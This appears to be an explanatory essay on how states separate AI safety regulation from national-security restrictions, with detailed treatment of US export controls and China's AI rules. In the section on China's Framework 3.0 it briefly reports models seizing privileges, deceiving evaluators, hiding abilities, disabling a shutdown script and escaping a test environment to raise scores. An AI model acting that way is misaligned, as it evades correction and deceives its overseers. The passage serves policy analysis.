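# AI safety regulation and national security restrictions on AI: how states justify each

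## Safety rules and security restrictions: what each does and how they meet

Governments limit artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Safety regulation sets rules for how developers and users build, test, release and monitor AI systems, to prevent harm from those systems. Security restrictions limit who may obtain AI chips, models or research, and governments justify them by citing national security.

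A safety regulator can require a developer to test a model before release, report incidents, monitor the system in use, and correct or recall it when it does damage. These duties fall on whoever makes or runs the system, and a developer who meets them may sell to anyone. A security agency's restrictions depend on who the recipient is. The agency can require a licence to export goods or knowledge, screen foreign investment in domestic firms, keep research secret, or blacklist named companies, which cannot get off the list by promising to use the product carefully.

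Some tools can serve either safety rules or security restrictions. A government laboratory that measures how well a model can hack may give the result to a product regulator or to the officials who run export licensing. The test is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as a safety or a security measure depends on what the state does with the result.

### One Chinese word for both

Engineers make a similar distinction between safety, which concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security, which concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, applies it to self-driving cars. A car whose sensors misjudge the road has a safety problem even if no part has failed. A forged software update installed by an attacker is a security problem, and it may cause a crash that the safety engineers thought they had ruled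 out. National security differs from both because it protects the state. A defence ministry may still worry about a model that works as designed and is secure against every intruder if the person using it works for a rival army.

Chinese commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Stanford University researchers note in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that it appears in the Chinese terms for AI safety, national security and cybersecurity. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the distinction was lost on Chinese readers, Zhao explains, because the customary translations of both names contain *anquan*. Zhao would like engineers to reserve *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. Chinese laws and standards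 already use *anquan* for both, so the ambiguity will last a long time.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, which can cause misunderstanding. A Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese thinking about catastrophic AI risk (2024) found that the word often makes it unclear which kind of extreme risk a speaker means. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* and released it in Chinese and English. Some Western observers took such documents as a sign that China shares their concerns. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence". Chinese leader Xi Jinping also used *anquan* in a 2026 speech when he objected to "overstretching" national security, so that phrase needs careful reading too.

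Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference by computing which words were most closely associated with "safety" or *anquan* in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest word was "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. *Anquan* was also the only term that linked technical words such as "model" and "data" to political ones such as "society". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers regulate different things using the same words. Their American result is much weaker than their European one. They moved a 15-word window across each text, and "robustness" appeared in only 15 windows of the American sample, which is what a single mention would produce. For readers of translated policy, the measure attached to the word, whether a test, a filing requirement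 or a ban on a supplier, is a better guide than the word itself.

### What there is to control

Safety rules and security restrictions both apply to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to their model weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make a model work, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot recall them afterward.

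Computing power is the main physical input to AI. Developers train and run large models on specialised chips linked in data centres. Unlike software, chips pass through factories, warehouses and ports, where officials can count them. American controls have concentrated on hardware, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*, and the few controls on AI software have covered narrow types of closed model. Cremean considers open-source models impossible to control, since anyone can already get them. She considers closed models only slightly safer, because rivals can steal or reverse-engineer them. Her claim about closed models is weaker, because she supports it largely with blog posts and trade articles, and imitating a model from its answers is much harder than copying its weights.

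### Export control and deemed exports

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or people. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports and the Treasury enforces sanctions. The Commerce Department mostly handles commercial AI through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military or similar uses. BIS gets this authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

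BIS keeps a list of items that need a licence. An item that isn't on the list may still need one if it is for a forbidden type of buyer or use. BIS can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed letter", that it needs a licence for specified exports.

Possible misuse is not enough to justify a control. Cremean gives the example of ammonium nitrate, which is used in improvised bombs but also as a fertiliser that farmers buy all over the world. For emerging technologies, the 2018 act directs officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development at home, and whether the control would slow its spread abroad. This test is demanding as written, but in Cremean's reading American courts tend to uphold the agencies' export decisions, so the weighing takes place mostly inside the government.

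Sharing technology can count as an export even if no equipment leaves the country, as Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* uses the term "deemed export" for any sharing of controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. If a person has ties to several foreign countries, their most recent citizenship or permanent residence normally determines which country the export is to. A parallel rule on "deemed re-exports" covers a foreign firm that passes American technology to an employee from a third country.

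The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. A customer who types questions into a hosted model sees neither the source code nor the weights, so applying the rule to that customer is harder to justify than applying it to an engineer who works on the model. The June 2026 US order against foreign access to two Anthropic models covered both customers and engineers.

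### Securitisation

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the step by which an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes a matter of survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, gives the standard account. An actor with authority, usually a government or part of one, declares that something faces an existential threat. The threatened thing is most often the state, though it may be an economy, a nation or the climate. An audience, which may be the public, a legislature or other members of the elite, then has to accept the claim. Until it does, the declaration is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Acceptance allows the actor to take measures that normal procedure would not permit, such as special powers, secrecy or force.

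This differs from putting an issue on the political agenda, where parties argue about it and the state spends money on it under the usual rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does but have never led a government to suspend civil rights. Buzan and his co-authors generally thought securitisation a bad thing because it limits debate. Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory* that they preferred to see issues return to normal bargaining. Some critics answer that certain dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. The theory cannot settle that dispute, because it explains how a claim of threat comes to be accepted, not whether it is true.

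The audience's role is the part of securitisation theory that fits AI least well. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts chip export controls, limits on Chinese investment and visa limits on Chinese researchers as successful securitisation. Yet an official can sign a licensing letter without first persuading the public. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, drops the requirement that an audience approve. In her account, securitisation succeeds when the actor, or someone under its instructions, acts and justifies the action by the threat. That is closer to how export control works. "Exceptional" also needs a looser reading here, because a licence rule under a statute is ordinary law. The secrecy of the criteria, or the lack of any way to challenge them, takes the rule out of ordinary politics.

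Louise Marie Hurel makes roughly this complaint in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written in June 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. She accepts that frontier models deserve security attention, but objects that a small circle now decides who may use them, and when, on terms that outsiders cannot see. She compares two forms of government access. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which anyone can read, let European officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. A June 2026 US executive order provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before release, but the threshold that determines which models qualify is classified.

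Hurel expects three consequences. Access will fragment as each company and government sets its own tiers. Countries outside the United States will be excluded and may turn to their own models or to Chinese open-weight ones. Governments will capture companies more easily, since a firm that negotiates alone has little leverage. Much of this is forecast, written within days of the events, and RUSI has a stake in the shared standards Hurel recommends because it runs a taskforce on secure access to frontier AI. Neither caveat affects the contrast between published and classified criteria.

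### A model that finds software flaws

An AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal gang break into them.

A legislature might treat this as a safety problem and require all developers of capable models to measure the skill before release, report the result to a regulator, build in safeguards and disclose serious misuse afterwards. Because the safeguards are built into the product, they would hinder criminals at home as much as spies abroad. Early warning would also give the people who maintain important software some time to patch it. But the requirements would not bind developers in other countries or stop a thief who copied the weights. A model could also pass the tests and still prove dangerous in skilled hands. RUSI notes that developers acknowledge that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for real attacks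 and that results vary with the tools around the model.

A government might instead treat the same finding as a security problem and ban foreign users, which it could do within days, without waiting for agreement on a test. Foreign misuse is a real danger. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. But a ban would keep such users out only if the company could identify them, and they have a strong incentive to lie about who they are. It would also leave domestic criminals with access while cutting off foreign defenders, including some who maintain programs that domestic hospitals and banks depend on. Attackers could also switch to open-weight models, which by mid-2026 were nearing the level of frontier models in tests of hacking skill, although RUSI still judged closed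 models better at the hardest work.

| | Testing duty for all developers | Ban on foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Would prevent | Release without safeguards; some misuse by anyone, at home or abroad | Open use by foreign nationals, including hostile states |
| Would miss | Stolen weights; foreign developers; dangers that the tests fail to detect | Domestic criminals; foreigners under false names; open-weight models |
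| Main cost | Delay and expense for developers | Lost access for foreign defenders and allies |

The testing duty is better suited to crime in general, but a restriction may be the only measure quick enough to stop a particular foreign service that is about to use the model. A government could also combine the two, or give vetted defenders fuller access than everyone else. Hurel finds reasonable arguments for such tiered access, provided that the criteria are public and the people left out have some recourse. Neither measure addresses weak passwords or staff who fall for phishing emails, and she worries that attention to frontier models will draw effort away from basic defences against these problems.

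### Three ways the two can meet

A security restriction can help enforce safety rules. The clearest design is "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs, such as chips, from states that stay outside. Withholding chips would support the safety rules because a developer could not escape them simply by moving to a country that has none. If the participating states did not regulate at home, the same chip controls would only deny technology to rivals.

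Security concerns can also displace safety work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues this from the history of nuclear power. In the middle of the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr developed methods for deciding how much risk from a technology a society should accept. He suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers were to estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators were to decide what was tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now use talk of an arms race with China to set looser limits themselves, above all for military systems. Part of their argument rests on the poor performance of AI at the time and is weaker now that models have improved, but the question of who sets the limits remains.

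The names of public bodies also suggest that security is displacing safety. Besides the British renaming, RUSI notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, has turned its mandate towards national security. But a new name is weak evidence of displacement, and a list of the tests these bodies have stopped running would be better evidence.

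Finally, politicians and companies can use a security argument to reject safety rules outright. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their military and intelligence services. Politicians can therefore cite the same rivalry both to restrict foreign access to AI and to oppose testing requirements at home.

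Abiri replies that the argument holds only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers, and speed without safeguards makes a country safer. On the first condition, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of the race could answer that even a short lead is worth having if the decisive capability arrives during it. On the second, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, and it is uncertain how far those findings apply to AI. His third point is the strongest. Rules against the misuse of models for hacking or bioweapons protect national security directly, so a government that scraps them in the name of security has to explain what will replace them.

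### Six questions for every case

Because the same finding can support either kind of measure, the label that a government chooses reveals little. Six questions make the cases comparable:

1. What harm does the government name? "Foreign users could attack hospitals" is a claim that others can examine, and "technological leadership" is much harder to test.
2. What evidence does it show, and to whom? Some evidence has to stay secret, but a court or an independent evaluator may still be able to see it.
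3. Who is covered? A rule may apply to all developers or to one company, and to all users or only to foreigners.
4. Who decides, and under what law? A product regulator, a trade official and an intelligence agency work under different duties to consult and to give reasons.
5. Who can review the decision? Courts, legislatures and outside experts may each have a role, and a right of appeal means little if judges routinely defer.
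6. When does it end? Some measures have an expiry date or a condition that the company can meet, while others last until the official who imposed them changes course.

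## China: safety rules at home and the objection to "overstretching" national security

Chinese leader Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech on global AI governance. In the second of his four points, he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). In the next sentence, he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others.

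The first request is for safety regulation. The second is an objection to security restrictions, chiefly the American controls that have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Chinese officials had made this complaint for years. Xinhua's *China prevents sci-tech innovation from becoming game of rich countries* (2025) reported that Lou Qinjian, a spokesman for the national legislature, used almost the same words about "politicizing economic and technological issues" in March 2025. The usual Chinese verb for "overstretching", *fanhua*, means to generalise, and the charge is that a government treats ordinary trade or research as a security matter.

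Foreign accounts have tended to repeat only half of the message. Ng and Chan's Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), covers the complaint about overstretching but leaves out the remarks on human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes the passage on human control in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) but stops just before the sentence on overstretching.

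### Earlier versions of the two requests

Both requests go back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. China proposed in the initiative that AI systems be tested according to their level of risk and kept under human control. It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that fits American chip controls without naming them. MIRI notes that the initiative also supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

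In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the small body at the top of the Communist Party. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same measures he would later list in Shanghai. According to the published summary, his answer to the American restrictions was mostly to urge China to become self-reliant in chips and basic software.

Three months later China presented an action plan to that year's Shanghai conference. The tenth point of *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published by Xinhua, covers risk testing, the sharing of threat information and emergency response. The plan reduced the trade complaint to a request to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers". In the 2026 speech, the country's leader publicly restated the complaint at full strength, in the same paragraph as the safety agenda.

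### What developers in China have to do

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. China instead regulates AI through separate instruments, which differ in whom they bind and what they cover.

| Instrument | Force | Frontier risks | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of generative AI services (2023) | Binds providers to the public in mainland China | A passage of advice, with no test | Central, with numerical pass marks |
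| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding law, but addressed to the state | General risk monitoring | Left to other clauses and rules |
| National emergency plan (2025) | Directs government bodies | AI emergencies, without a threshold | No AI-specific rule |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Advice | Detailed | Illegal output is one risk among many |

In practice, China applies its AI safety rules mainly through a filing system. The system is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement covers most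 public chatbots.

The provider first tests the model or hires someone to test it. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the file, try the model and pass the case to the national office. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model needs only a simpler registration.

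TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the pass marks in a 2024 technical document. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 percent of those on a permitted list. The permitted list includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. A national standard with much the same content followed in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a provider that ignores it is very unlikely to get through the filing.

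The first group of risks in this scheme covers breaches of "core socialist values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. In the same document, TC260 tells providers to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. TC260 limits how often a chatbot may fail on political content, but it attaches no question bank or pass mark to these other risks.

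The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The exemption spares researchers a lot of paperwork. But a laboratory's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, and that model could become dangerous if someone stole it or it malfunctioned before the laboratory had filed any paperwork.

Regulators have added binding rules for other narrow problems. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Interim measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect the same week as Xi's speech, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese engineering research centre.

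### Duties for the state

The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, ranks higher than the filing rules but requires less of companies. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules but places no new duty on developers to test a model or report an accident.

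The national emergency plan works in a similar way. The Party and the State Council revised it in February 2025 and listed AI risks with epidemics and cyberattacks among the threats officials should prepare for. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to match the national one, which gives Xi's phrase "emergency response" some practical force. But the plan does not define an AI emergency. Officials could apply it to a wave of forged videos or to a model that copies itself out of a laboratory, which would need very different responders.

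### Framework 3.0

The fullest Chinese official account of frontier risk is an advisory document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance and with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and hardware. Application risks come from mistakes and misuse. Secondary risks are the effects on society, the environment and ethics, including, at the extreme, AI that escapes human control.

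A safety researcher in London or San Francisco would recognise much of the first class. TC260 describes models that seize system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, it mentions models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that humans may be unable to control its speed and direction. One of the five governing principles repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word.

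TC260 also compares the weaknesses of closed and open models. Outsiders find it hard to audit the safeguards of a closed model because the company designs them alone. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Chinese companies lead the world in open-weight models, so the weaknesses of open models are largely China's own problem.

The framework's classification also covers China's dispute with the United States. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 lists countries that use "technological monopoly and export controls" to block development and cut off chips, software and tools. This makes a foreign licence rule an *anquan* risk, alongside flawed chips and poisoned training data, so a count of the framework's pages on "AI safety" would include a complaint about trade.

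The law firm Haynes Boone described the first version of the framework as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, and the third version keeps the same form. TC260's ethics guideline of May 2026 also creates no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

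Advice can become a requirement in practice, as the 2024 test document did once officials began judging filings by it. If the CAC began judging filings by the framework's material on deception or autonomous hacking, it would have frontier testing without a new statute. The Carnegie Endowment treated version 2.0 of the framework as evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand risk, including the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, and discussed this alongside the Party's older concern with content. The framework is weaker evidence of what companies do.

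China also lacks a public body with a clear mandate to test frontier models. Its counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Drawing on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese documents, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the association exists mainly to represent the country abroad. Some of its member institutions do test models for risks ranging from damage to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often can't judge the quality of the tests. In July 2025 the association's members presented a new set of voluntary industry commitments, which added frontier risks to the pledge of December 2024. One member, a state research academy, was to follow up on the commitments through disclosure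 and testing, according to Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*.

### How specialists read "loss of control"

Near the end of his speech Xi said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, considers this the newest part of the speech. She explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese policy has long used the word "controllable", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic suppliers. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is more specific and probably refers to AI systems that people can no longer control. Xi had used the term in January 2026 about future technologies in general, but Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which he applied it to AI. Chinese diplomats had already raised the concern about AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations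 told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

Arcesati doubts that the phrase shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. She sees one hint of such concern in Xi's mention of "inherent and secondary risks", since an inherent risk may lie in the model's design. But an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before, suggested a wider meaning of human control, including people's judgement and power in an age of AI. The framework, published two months after she wrote, strengthens the hint because it uses the same pair of terms and lists deceptive models under "inherent". This is TC260's reading of the terms, though, and Xi may have meant something narrower.

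Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, but Xi moved it up. She explains that Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged. Now that they are close to the frontier, she argues, China has to address others' concerns if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models, the general models on which companies build their products. She also saw an opening for talks with Washington, and in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI.

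Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. She also expects China to stay with open source for now, because cheap open models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. These policies conflict when a model is both popular and dangerous. The proposals of October 2026, which took the form of export rules, gave a first indication of how Beijing would handle that conflict.

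### The export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, a few weeks after President Donald Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, China added technology for recommending content to individual users to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed permission to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. The Commerce Ministry presented the change as an ordinary revision aimed at no particular company. It is unclear what danger would arise if an American buyer acquired this technology. In practice, the change let China veto the sale, and a licence for the algorithm was still part of the negotiations in 2025.

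China's next large step began with private talks, which The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Their concerns included American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. On 17 July, Xi told his audience in Shanghai to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

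The public proposal of 16 October was milder than those talks had suggested. The ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Unlike the American order of June 2026, which cut off use, the draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad.

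The outright bans cover technology with which AI generates malicious code and varies it to escape detection, while AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. The ministry explained these restrictions in the language of safety. In a statement published by CCTV News as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), it said such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and might harm humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them. It justified the export ban as a way to keep AI under human control, a phrase Xi had used three months earlier to ask for safety regulation.

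The ministry has a good case for restricting malicious code, because it names a harm that others can examine and few legitimate customers need the product. The exemptions fit the stated danger less well. The draft promises automatic licences for open-source releases and doesn't cover technology that is already public. On the ministry's summary, a company might have to wait for approval to sell a restricted flaw-finding tool to one hospital abroad, but would get a licence at once to release the same tool as open source. The open-source exemption makes sense if the aim is to spread Chinese models and keep some know-how at home, but it does little to stop criminals, who could download the tool.

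Other entries have even less to do with dangerous AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party-controlled Global Times, lists models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence or core government work. The wish to keep these secret is conventional. The article also lists design methods for stacked AI chips and manufacturing techniques for solar cells. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that the catalogue protects the country's "economic and technological rights and interests" and keeps foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the chairman of a Chinese solar company expected the controls to move competition "from price to quality and value". These are arguments for industrial policy, and a government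 can make them openly without mentioning security.

One part of the scheme is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which says that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models and still can, but the government now learns in advance what is leaving the country.

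### Rare earths for AI "with potential military uses"

China's nearest equivalent to the American chip controls is its set of export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. China processes most of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced that certain products made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, and research on AI with potential military uses.

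The ministry said it acted because foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users. That is a recognisable security concern, and the United States uses similar rules to control foreign goods made with American technology. But "potential military uses" is a very broad test for AI, since it covers any frontier model and any model that translates, plans deliveries or reads satellite images. The test would have given officials wide discretion over chip factories in countries that had done nothing to China. An exporter refused a licence has little recourse, because China's Export Control Law allows an appeal within the administration and makes the result final.

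Beijing suspended the October rules for a year in November 2025, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the pause to 10 January 2027, and that the rules were among several trade measures it put on hold while the two sides negotiated. The pause did not cover the earlier rare-earth controls from April 2025.

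A second suspension helps distinguish China's security motive from its bargaining. In 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. That ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and a Chinese trade researcher described the extension as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". But Beijing kept in force the first clause of the same notice, which forbids dual-use exports to American military users. By giving up one clause in trade talks and keeping the other, Beijing has shown fairly clearly that it considers only the military ban necessary for its defence.

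### Foreign chips and the sale of AI companies

China also restricts foreign AI chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, contained "backdoors" through which outsiders could track it or shut it off. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator published no technical finding, but it had some reason to ask, because members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location. Later that year Reuters reported guidance that state-funded data centres should use only domestic AI chips, and that those at an early stage of construction should remove foreign ones.

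A check for hidden access is an ordinary security measure because it protects a computer system. An instruction to buy Chinese products regardless of the result is harder to defend on that ground, but it fits the self-reliance that Xi called for at the Politburo session. It also guards against a real weakness, since the United States can cut off a country that depends on American chips. Chinese officials would call that a security interest, with some justification, and American officials argue similarly about their own country's dependence on Chinese minerals.

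China also uses reviews of company sales to control technology. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had Chinese founders and had moved to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The concern was that know-how developed in China would leave with the firm. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, decisions from security reviews of foreign investments are final, so the parties can't challenge them in court.

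### Inconsistency and countermeasures

Critics find it odd that the government behind these measures complains about overstretching. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) calls Xi's objection "brazen" because Beijing has itself treated trade, data, finance and rare earths as security matters. The Strategist belongs to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which gets part of its money from Australia's defence department and has long been hostile to Beijing, but Chinese law supports the charge. The National Security Law of 2015 counts sustainable economic and social development, and the state's "other major interests", as part of national security, a definition that excludes hardly anything.

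One of Beijing's two replies is that other countries do the same. In the October statement, the ministry said that all major economies control exports in these fields, and called its own revision routine and not aimed at any country. Cui adds that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports regularly. This is true, and it answers the charge that China's controls are unusual, but it also makes it harder for Beijing to object to American controls on principle.

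The other reply is that China is retaliating, and a state under restriction may well think that complaining alone will achieve nothing. Article 48 of the Export Control Law allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China's security and interests. The timing supports this reply in the case of rare earths. China issued the October 2025 rules ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and years after the first US controls on AI chips, which China has also challenged at the World Trade Organization.

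The two replies cannot both defend the same restriction, because a routine measure aimed at nobody cannot also be retaliation. Retaliation fits the rare earth controls, while the AI entries in the export catalogue are, by the ministry's own account, routine. Calling a measure retaliation explains why a state acted but does not show that the measure reduces any danger. The 0.1 percent rule would also have applied to firms in countries that had no part in the dispute, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's objection to placing one country's security over that of others.

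A narrower version of his complaint is still reasonable, which is that a government invoking security should name the harm and fit the measure to it. China's bans on exporting malicious-code technology and on dual-use sales to American military users roughly meet that standard, but its controls on solar techniques and the algorithm behind TikTok don't. Neither government would like applying the standard to itself, but it is more useful than the general slogan about "overstretching" security because it separates the American restrictions that are justified from those that aren't.

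### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body in July 2025. Governments signed the founding agreement of that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries signed with China, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan; The Strategist also lists Malaysia and Indonesia. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is meant to promote AI development and governance, with particular attention to poorer countries.

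Xi announced Chinese aid alongside it: 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed WAICO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). This is the host's summary of their speeches, and Guterres's presence doesn't make WAICO a UN body. The consultant George Chen told the Associated Press that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

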